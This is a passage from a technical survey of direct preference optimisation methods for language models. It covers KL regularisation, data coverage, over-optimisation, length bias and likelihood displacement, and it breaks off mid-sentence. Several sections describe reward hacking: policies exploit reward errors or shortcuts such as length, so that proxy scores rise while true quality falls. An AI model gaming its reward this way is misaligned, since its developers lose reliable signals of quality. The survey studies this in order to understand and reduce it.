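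The change also gives the implicit reward a different meaning. Under IPO, β times the log-ratio estimates how often an answer wins, so it barely distinguishes a 99% preference from a 99.9% one. It also depends on the competing answers, so a developer can change IPO's reward by collecting different answers to compare, even if people's preferences stay the same. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO for its analysis because the formula for the optimum separates the reference policy from the distribution that supplies the competing answers.

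Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers. In one test, one answer beat each of the other three 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO chose this answer, while DPO chose one that won 99% of comparisons with one rival but only 25% against each of the other two. The DPO loss alone cannot explain DPO's choice, because if comparisons are spread evenly over the pairs, a Bradley–Terry fit produces the Borda ranking, which also puts IPO's choice first.

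### Answers that are missing from the data

IPO limits the gap within each pair, but neither its loss nor DPO's depends on the pair's total probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers and two labels. The labels rank y1 and y2 in opposite orders, and neither includes y3. If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives y1 and y2 equal probability, whatever probability it gives y3.

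| Policy (y1, y2, y3) | Average DPO loss | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3333) | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0002) | 0.693 | 0.40 |
| (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9998) | 0.693 | 1.10 |

The last two policies are close to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are best treated as limits because the log-ratio is undefined for an answer with zero probability. A KL penalty on the policy's own answers would select the first of the three policies. The DPO loss is the same for all three, whatever the value of β.

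IPO has the same weakness. Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a single minimum if the data can include every answer the reference model can give. They also give a three-answer example with infinitely many minima when one answer is missing from the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues more generally that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not the probability of either, so its KL regularisation fails too.

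Real datasets are far sparser than this example. A prompt with one labelled pair gives the loss only one ratio to fit, out of an enormous number of possible answers. The loss then has many minima, and the one that training approaches depends on the network and the optimiser. In the three-answer example, a policy that starts at the reference would stay there, because the two labels cancel.

A network with shared parameters can behave differently. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested a small recurrent network that chooses among three options at each step, as a language model chooses tokens. They first fine-tuned it on a preferred sequence, then trained it on a single pair of sequences with DPO, IPO or SLiC (whose loss stops falling once the gap reaches a set margin). All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

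Even so, real models tend to move further from the reference when β is smaller. In the same paper, this held for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under all three methods, and IPO generally produced the smallest KL divergence at a given setting. β has this effect partly because the weight on a pair in DPO's gradient shrinks as βh grows. The weight falls to 0.05 at h = 6 if β = 0.5, but only at h = 30 if β = 0.1. Hu and colleagues also point to early stopping and weight decay, which keep a network's parameters from moving far. Choosing β still does not guarantee any particular KL divergence.

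### How much coverage each method needs

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formally compare DPO with RLHF on this weakness. They assume that the labelled answers come from the reference model and that the fitted reward is accurate on average on them, with mean squared error ε. How well this accuracy carries over to the trained policy's answers depends on the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the policy gives an answer a thousand times as often as the reference model does, the reward's error on that answer counts a thousand times as much in the average over the policy's answers.

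Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant C_global for every policy and every answer. Local coverage requires a bound, C_local, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Ignoring constant factors, the shortfall from the best achievable net reward (true reward minus the KL penalty) is at most:

DPO: C_global × √ε

RLHF: C_local × √ε

If the policy can be any distribution, C_global is at least as large as the number of possible answers, so the bound for DPO gives no useful guarantee.

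RLHF needs only local coverage because its objective limits the KL divergence directly. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and the optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on the learned reward minus the penalty. The optimal policy's penalty therefore can't exceed its extra reward, which is at most 2R, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. This limit can be loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it is 100, and C_local can grow exponentially with this limit.

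To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers, of which the reference gives only y1 and y2. Suppose the reference gives each half the time, both have a true reward of 0, and β = 0.1. A policy whose implicit reward is −0.01 for both answers has an error of only 0.01, but it gives y1 and y2 45.2% of the time each, leaving 9.5% for y3. Since the reference never gives y3, the reverse KL divergence is infinite and the net reward is minus infinity.

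The proof shows that such a policy exists among those that meet the accuracy condition, but not that DPO would return it, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. A table-like policy that starts at the reference gives y3 zero probability, and nothing in the loss would raise that probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the DPO objective to exclude any policy that gives an answer the reference never gives, including the one in the proof.

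Language models also give every answer a nonzero probability, so the KL divergence would be finite in practice. If the reference gave y3 a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the divergence in the example would be 8.45 and the penalty about 0.85. An average reward error of 0.01 could still lead to a serious failure, but training would have to find this particular policy. The recurrent network's behaviour makes such a move plausible but does not show how often it happens in large models.

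The comparison also assumes that the reward is bounded in RLHF but not in DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model could give y3 an unlimited score. They defend the difference by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise an explicit reward, whereas the log-ratio has no natural bound.

### Measuring the distance with fresh samples

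Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), restores the missing measurement. At each step the method computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. The current policy also writes new answers, which the method uses to estimate the reverse KL divergence. Training then minimises

DPO loss + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the added penalty. The new answers need no labels, so HyPO uses neither a reward model nor a value model, but it does give up DPO's saving on text generation.

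They compared the two methods on TL;DR summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs per setting.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries while staying closer to the reference. It also limited drift better than DPO when training the larger model for five passes through the data.

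The gains in general conversation were smaller. Training only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with HyPO gave a length-corrected win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores two-turn conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO's win rate on summaries remained below published results for PPO. This may be because HyPO uses fresh samples only to measure how far the policy has moved, while PPO also scores them, which gives the policy feedback on answers that were not in the original pairs. The PPO results come from a separate paper, however, so the difference could have other causes.

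### A stronger penalty

Measuring the KL divergence properly may still not be enough. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to guard against errors in the reward in both DPO and RLHF. The penalty grows with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so a huge increase in a rare answer's probability adds little to it. If a policy raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 10%, the answer adds only 1.15 to the reverse KL. Yet a dataset of 100,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy would probably not contain that answer, so the answer's fitted reward could be badly wrong.

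Their alternative is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which, apart from constants, is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own answers. The answer in the example would add 10,000 to this average. Huang and colleagues prove that the average error in the policy's rewards is at most about √((1 + χ²) × ε), so penalising the χ² divergence helps limit this error.

χPO puts this penalty into DPO by changing one function. Writing z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit rewards are:

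DPO: β log z

χPO: β(z + log z)

The rest of the loss stays the same, except that χPO clips very large reward gaps. The z term comes from the χ² penalty and the log z term from the KL penalty. χPO keeps the log z term because the optimal policy under the χ² penalty alone can give some answers zero probability, which makes it impossible to recover their rewards from the policy.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. Under χPO, the limit is roughly 11 times as likely.

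Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four answers and n labelled pairs. Here, n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The reference model gives A half the time, B and C once in 2,000 times each, and D otherwise. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The model being trained can represent only two rewards: the true one, and one that swaps the values of B and C. In about 14% of datasets, neither B nor C appears, so both rewards fit the data equally well. The table shows what happens if training settles on the wrong one.

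| Policy | A | C | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

No method could learn from these data that B is best. But the data do show that A is better than D, and χPO uses that information without favouring an answer nobody has judged.

RLHF with the same wrong reward would reach the same policy as DPO, so the implicit form does not cause the problem here. Estimating the KL divergence from fresh samples would not help either, because the penalty for the DPO policy's divergence of 7.1 is only 0.36 at this β, less than the 0.5 by which the wrong reward for C exceeds that for A. Fresh labels would help, because a policy that usually answers C would soon produce comparisons in which people chose A over C 62% of the time.

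A larger β also protects DPO in this case. At β = 0.2, the policy gives A 91% of the time and C only 1%. But to avoid the failure, β has to stay above about 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 for n = 1,000 pairs and still 0.036 for a million. A β that large prevents the policy from making full use of small reward differences on other prompts. χPO can reduce β in proportion to 1/√n, which is about a 32-fold reduction as n grows from 1,000 to a million.

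The general result is a single-policy guarantee. Let C(π′) be the average of π′/π_ref over the answers of any comparison policy π′. Ignoring constants, χPO's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most

√(C(π′) × log N / n)

where N is the number of policies the model can represent. The bound depends on how well the data cover π′, whereas DPO's depends on the worst-covered policy the model could produce. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a model able to represent the optimum, bounded implicit rewards and a β chosen to suit π′. The omitted constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. If preferences can be cyclic, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can offer a guarantee of this kind.

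They tested χPO on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With one pass over the data at β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen β much better than DPO. Some of this advantage comes from how the comparison is set up, since χPO has an additional penalty at every β.

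Several groups had proposed a simpler safeguard, which adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping the reference's answers likely. Their guarantees require the set of rewards the model can represent to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this condition. In the four-answer example, the reference gives B and C equally often, so both policies score the same on the supervised term, and it cannot separate the right reward from the wrong one. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to the example and prove that no choice of β or of the term's weight then gives a guarantee like χPO's. Supervised terms can still help with the separate problem of a fall in the probability of preferred answers.

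### Does the penalty protect what is already good?

Hu and colleagues criticise DPO for applying the same β to every prompt. They prove, under mild conditions, that if the reference policy already behaves ideally on some prompts and badly on others, then DPO, IPO and a broad family of similar losses cannot improve the policy on the second group without making it worse on the first.

Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as one whose probabilities match people's choices. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the ideal policy gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. Even when the reference policy already does this, DPO raises A's share to 88% at β = 1 and to almost 100% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, DPO and IPO both approach a policy that gives only the most preferred answer. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in the same family approaches the ideal policy in this limit.

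Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. RLHF also favours the higher-reward answer more strongly than people do, because its objective is to raise the average reward. On a factual question, a model that never gave the wrong answer would be better than one that gave it 27% of the time to match its raters. The objection to favouring one answer so strongly is more serious when several answers are legitimate and variety matters. It applies to the KL-penalised objective that DPO shares with RLHF, not to the use of a log-ratio as the reward.

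Hu and colleagues propose two losses, both called EXPO, that don't use an implicit reward. One fits the ratio between the policy's probabilities directly to people's choices and adds a forward KL penalty computed on the reference model's answers. The other trains the policy's share for y+, π(y+|x)/(π(y+|x) + π(y−|x)), towards a weighted average of the reference model's share and the label. In a test with three answers and ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO came close to those values with a very weak penalty, while DPO and IPO converged on the first answer alone. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, both EXPO losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO on HH-RLHF.

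EXPO does not fully solve the problem of unseen answers, though. The weighted-average version depends only on the ratio within each labelled pair, so it constrains y3 no more than DPO does. The forward KL penalty in the other version would prevent the policy from moving all the probability away from y1 and y2, but it penalises a partial shift only slightly. In Song and colleagues' example, moving 9.5% of the probability to y3 adds only 0.1 to the forward KL but 8.45 to the reverse KL.

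The matching policy is also a poor target for whole texts. It is the policy RLHF would produce at β = 1 from a reference that gives every answer equal probability, so it likewise gives gibberish too much total probability. Even if each gibberish string were 500 million times less likely than a good answer, gibberish strings outnumber good answers by a far larger factor. EXPO therefore still needs the reference model to keep its output fluent.

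## How answer quality changes as the model moves away from its reference

The DPO loss does not measure the KL divergence between the policy and its reference, so a developer can learn how far the policy has moved only by sampling from it. Researchers have found that as this distance grows, the quality of the policy's answers usually rises and then falls. The fall is called over-optimisation, and researchers measured it in RLHF before they looked for it in DPO.

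### The curve for explicit reward models

Tracing this curve takes more human judgements than researchers can afford to buy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as the true reward.

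The small models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the reverse KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − b log d)

where α and b are constants that depend on the reward model. (The paper writes β for b, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.) The gain peaks at d = exp(α/b − 1) and is gone by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

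The true reward can fall only if large errors are especially common among the highest-scoring answers. Random error alone isn't enough, because if the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a higher score still means a higher true reward on average, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests.

Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't improve the curve, but only made the policy stop earlier along it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

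### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no fixed score to over-optimise, because the implicit reward changes with the policy. Nor can a developer detect the problem by watching the average implicit reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimal policy for any reward r improves on the reference by exactly

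E_π(r) − E_ref(r) = β × (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π))

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the average reward rises from 0.9 to 1.375. This increase of 0.475 is the sum of the two divergences, 0.232 and 0.243. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the formula always holds for that reward. Any policy that has moved from its reference therefore scores higher than the reference on its own implicit reward, however bad its answers are.

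In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as an outside judge instead. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. The judge compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out Reddit posts with the dataset's summaries, at the end of training and at four earlier checkpoints.

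With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, most runs did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. Each run made only one pass through the data, so the decline did not come from seeing the same pairs repeatedly. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on HH-RLHF.

When win rate replaced true reward, the formula from Gao and colleagues had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but not specifically the formula's logarithm. The formula also falls without limit as d grows, but a win rate cannot go below zero, so the formula can only describe the range that the experiments covered.

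IPO was the most stable method, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. This may be because IPO narrows a gap that has exceeded its target. SLiC, which only stops widening the gap, declined much as DPO did.

The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference, had the lowest win rates and began to decline almost at once. In RLHF, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence when trained against the same reward model, but larger reward models led to higher true reward. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model. That could explain why size matters more in DPO, but Rafailov and colleagues tested no models above 6.9 billion parameters.

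### Reward accuracy and win rate

The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs is a poor guide for choosing β or a checkpoint, because it does not reliably track the quality of the model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. Training loss predicted win rate no better.

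With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could hide a weak relationship. But a larger experiment by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, led to the same conclusion. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to relabel four datasets and to judge the trained policies on 2,048 prompts. They compared ordinary IPO with an online version, in which a smaller preference model, trained on the same relabelled data, picks the winners.

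| | Offline IPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly | 60% to 70% | below 50% |
| Peak win rate | lower on all four datasets | higher on all four datasets |

Both versions showed the rise and fall. Among the offline policies, accuracy and win rate had little correlation.

Better coverage did not explain the online advantage. When Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and gave them to offline IPO in random order, the gap remained on three of the four datasets. Pairs of better answers, written by the final online policy, helped even less. Offline training improved when the answers came from a policy close to the one at the start of training.

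Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain why accuracy and win rate can diverge. Accuracy weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset, while win rate weights each answer by how often the model produces it. The two measures diverge when the model favours answers that are missing from the dataset.

Drawing pairs from the current policy does not fully solve this. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, the reference gives each answer half the time, and β = 1. A policy that gives A 95% of the time wins 60% of comparisons with the reference. A policy that gives A only 73% of the time has a lower DPO loss, but its win rate is 55%. The second policy is at least closer to the reference. Zhang and Ranganath also construct a case in which the loss improves but neither the win rate nor the KL divergence does.

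They found that training loss and win rate were more closely linked in RLHF than in DPO. Across RLHF variants that differed in objective, β and source of preferences, lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate. For DPO, they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

An implicit reward can therefore rank labelled pairs correctly without being faithful in the sense that matters for optimisation, which is that raising it improves the answers. A developer can use held-out accuracy to check whether DPO has learned from the labels, but not to decide whether to stop training.

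### Length as a learned shortcut

People tend to prefer slightly longer answers. In HH-RLHF, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that Pythia 2.8B models trained on these datasets with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

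The KL-penalised optimum can turn a weak bias into a strong one. Suppose 50 extra tokens add 0.25 to the fitted reward. People would then choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, but at β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 148. RLHF with the same reward would have the same effect.

Explicit reward models also have length biases, but these don't always favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Allen Institute was more accurate when the correct solution was concise (81.2%) than when it was verbose (56.2%).

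The implicit reward may add a length bias of its own. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) includes a proof that DPO's training process is itself sensitive to answer length. The paper's modified loss shortened answers by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

Park and colleagues looked for the shortcut in the reward itself by fitting a straight line to predict an answer's implicit reward from its length. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward among answers in the dataset, but 30% to 46% among the policy's own answers. They conclude that the reward extrapolates a length bias to unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues ran the same regression on more models and found that length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in those that stayed closer to the reference. They hypothesise that a model relies on simple features when its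 capacity is limited or it is kept close to the reference.

But part of this correlation is automatic. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and on the policy's own answers each token adds a non-negative amount on average. If that amount is 0.05 and β = 0.1, a 100-token answer has an average implicit reward of 0.5 and a 200-token answer 1.0, even if training taught the policy nothing about length. The doubling of answer length is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the regression.

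Park and colleagues correct for length by charging the policy c units of reward per token in the RLHF objective. Repeating DPO's derivation with this charge gives the loss

−log σ(r̂(x, y+) − r̂(x, y−) + c(|y+| − |y−|))

Suppose c = 0.01 and people choose one answer over another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term supplies the whole gap, so the best gap in implicit reward is 0. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the best gap is 2. The implicit reward no longer matches the labels because, by design, it leaves out a fixed credit per token.

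The corrected models' win rates were nearly 20% better on HH-RLHF and nearly 15% better on TL;DR than those of ordinary DPO models whose answers had the same average length. On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, by which point its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The corrected model kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL divergence.

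That run used a single value of β. Rafailov and colleagues also applied the correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR over a range of KL divergences. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse, so length is evidently not the only feature that training exploits.

### How much improvement the labels can support

More labels should let a policy move further before its answers get worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* quantifies this with an upper bound on the gain in average true reward:

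s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here, s is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence from the reference, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound assumes independent, normally distributed rewards. It applies regardless of how a method uses the comparisons, so it covers DPO as well as RLHF.

Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the reference cannot raise the bound but can still do harm. Extra data raises the bound slowly. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the largest possible gain by only 14%.

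In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels for training smaller reward models. For the smallest, with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The study selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training policies, so it tests the limit set by the data but not whether DPO can reach it.

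DPO policies often move much further from the reference than this limit justifies. With 92,000 pairs, the logarithmic term is at most 12.1, even if every answer is relevant to every prompt. Song and colleagues' DPO models, which were also trained on TL;DR, had KL divergences of 45 and 69. Under the theory's assumptions, much of that movement could not have brought any improvement. This does not prove that the models were over-optimised, because a policy can also change in ways that do not affect the reward, as Gao and colleagues point out.

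Errors in the reward do more harm as β falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the optimal policy for a flawed reward multiplies each answer's ideal probability by exp(error/β), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward overrates an answer by 0.3, this factor is 1.8 at β = 0.5, 20 at β = 0.1 and 403 at β = 0.05. The result assumes exact optimisation, so it leaves out any extra drift in DPO training.

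Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that they do not share. With DPO this takes a lot of compute, because each additional implicit reward requires training another policy. Errors common to all the models, such as those caused by a length bias in the labels, remain in the average.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measured how close methods come to the highest possible reward at each KL divergence, using one summarisation task and one safety task. DPO, PPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers within a group) all fell well short. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the limit but needed up to almost 10,000 answers per prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because it learned from preference data while the other methods optimised the same reward model that scored them.

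### What a GPT-4 judge can show

Most of the evidence on DPO relies on a language model to compare answers. GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). But two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found that correcting for chance lowered their agreement scores on MT-Bench by 33 to 41 points.

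Random mistakes by the judge make a win-rate curve flatter and noisier, but biases can change its shape. GPT-4 has tended to favour long answers, and DPO makes answers longer, so some of the early rise in win rate may reflect length alone. Park and colleagues think this is why ordinary DPO seems to reach its best performance so early. The same bias would hide part of a later decline, since answers keep getting longer, so a fall in win rate is stronger evidence of a real change in quality than the early rise is.

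Newer judges are less biased towards verbose answers. Norman and colleagues found only a very small bias. Formatting may be a greater concern. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred text with markdown formatting in 73% to 97% of comparisons. Two human annotators preferred it in 57%, but they compared only 30 pairs.

GPT-4's judgements may also differ from the preferences of the people who labelled the data. A policy could then lose more comparisons as it learned the labellers' preferences better. Tang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the same model to label the data and judge the answers, and they still found the rise and fall.

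Even an unbiased win rate measures only relative quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins with a refusal and then provides harmful instructions. It might win every comparison with an answer that gives the instructions directly, but it would still be unsafe.

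## Why training can lower the probability of preferred answers

DPO training often makes the preferred answers in its own dataset less probable. The loss still falls because the rejected answers usually lose proportionally more probability, which widens the gap between the two. Some of this decrease can be correct, since the exact optimum also lowers the probability of a preferred answer when other answers have much higher rewards. But preferred answers also lose probability to worse ones because of how a gradient step changes the network.

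### What the loss leaves open

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces the preference loss but

average of log π_end(y+|x) < average of log π_start(y+|x)

where both averages cover all the pairs in the dataset. A single pair is displaced if its own log π(y+|x) is lower at the end. Training normally starts from the reference model, so the displaced answers are the preferred answers with a negative implicit reward.

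Displacement differs from DPO's failure to correct misordered pairs, because a displaced answer is often still more probable than the rejected one, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. They call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as y+, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

The loss allows displacement because it depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −100 and β = 0.1. These three outcomes have the same loss:

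| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −95 | −115 | 20 | 0.127 |
| −70 | −90 | 20 | 0.127 |
| −130 | −150 | 20 | 0.127 |

In the last row, the preferred answer has become about 10¹³ times less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that the loss also does not control which other answers gain the lost probability. Reward accuracy does not reveal the problem either, because it counts all three outcomes as correct. Wills and colleagues give the same warning about their own accuracy measure.

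### When one step lowers both answers

Each DPO step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, so it is not obvious why the preferred answer should ever fall. It can fall because both pushes act on the same parameters. Let g+ and g− be the gradients of log π(y+|x) and log π(y−|x). A small step on one pair moves the parameters along g+ − g−, which changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to:

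Preferred: ‖g+‖² − g+·g−

Rejected: g+·g− − ‖g−‖²

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient, and the dot product g+·g− measures how much a step that raises one answer also raises the other. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, call ‖g+‖² self-reinforcement and the term subtracted from it coupling drag. The preferred answer falls when the drag is larger, which means that

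ρ × ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ > 1

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose ρ = 0.8:

| ‖g−‖/‖g+‖ | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises | rises |
| 1 | rises | falls |
| 1.5 | falls | falls |

Since ρ cannot exceed 1, a step on one pair lowers the preferred answer's probability only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient. Similarity between the answers is therefore not enough to lower it. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair in UltraFeedback in which both answers are "Female." The two answers' gradients cancel exactly, so the pair has no effect on training.

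An answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. Long or improbable answers therefore tend to have large gradients. The risk of lowering the preferred answer's probability is greatest when the rejected answer is similar but longer or less probable. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO can add to this risk, because making those answers more probable shrinks their gradients.

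Using Llama 3 8B after SFT, Yang and colleagues found that the dot product g+·g− was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. A positive dot product makes displacement possible but does not guarantee it, since the dot product must also exceed ‖g+‖². DPO then lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and dispreferred answers on the test set, so the fall was not limited to answers seen in training.

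Chen and colleagues also found that the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers usually point in similar directions in models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. On Pythia 2.8B, the probabilities of both answers often fell under DPO and IPO, two methods that give equal weight to raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the rejected one's. Chen and colleagues use equations for a single small training step to explain the direction of change, not to predict the whole course of training.

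### A three-token example

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, w, and the dot product w·h is that token's logit. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives each token's probability of coming next.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with output vectors No = (2, 1), Never = (2, 2) and Yes = (−2, −1). No and Never point in similar directions, and Yes is the exact opposite of No. If h is about (0.79, −0.69), the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The training data contain one label, which prefers No to Never. If only the hidden vector can move, DPO pushes it in the direction

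(2, 1) − (2, 2) = (0, −1)

Adding this vector to h changes the logits of No, Never and Yes by −1, −2 and +1. The table also shows the result of keeping h fixed and moving the output vectors by a step of the same size instead.

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Only the hidden vector moves | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Only the output vectors move | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

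If training changes only the hidden vector h, "No" becomes more probable relative to "Never", but the model now usually answers "Yes". If training changes only the output vectors, it adds h to the vector for "No", subtracts h from the vector for "Never", and leaves the vector for "Yes" unchanged, so "No" becomes more probable. In real training, the hidden and output vectors change together, and the result depends on which effect is stronger.

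The probability of No rises slightly before it falls, even when only the hidden vector moves. A token gains probability when the change in its logit is greater than the average change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. At first the average is −1.1, because Never is fairly probable and its logit falls fastest. No's logit changes by −1, so its probability rises to 0.604. As Never becomes less probable and Yes more probable, the average moves towards zero and No's probability starts to fall. A second step of the same length would leave No at 0.10 and Yes at 0.90.

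After the first step, the implicit rewards relative to the starting model, with β = 1, are −0.37 for No, −1.37 for Never and 1.63 for Yes. The reward correctly ranks No above Never in the labelled pair, with a gap of 1. No's negative reward is not an error in itself, because comparisons cannot fix the level of the reward. But Yes now has the highest reward, although it appears in no labelled pair.

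### Why a token with the opposite meaning can gain

Razin and colleagues developed this idea into a general theory. They treat each hidden vector as a parameter that training can adjust directly, a simplification called the unconstrained features model, and follow training in the limit of very small steps. For one prompt with single-token answers, they prove that the log-probability of y+ falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

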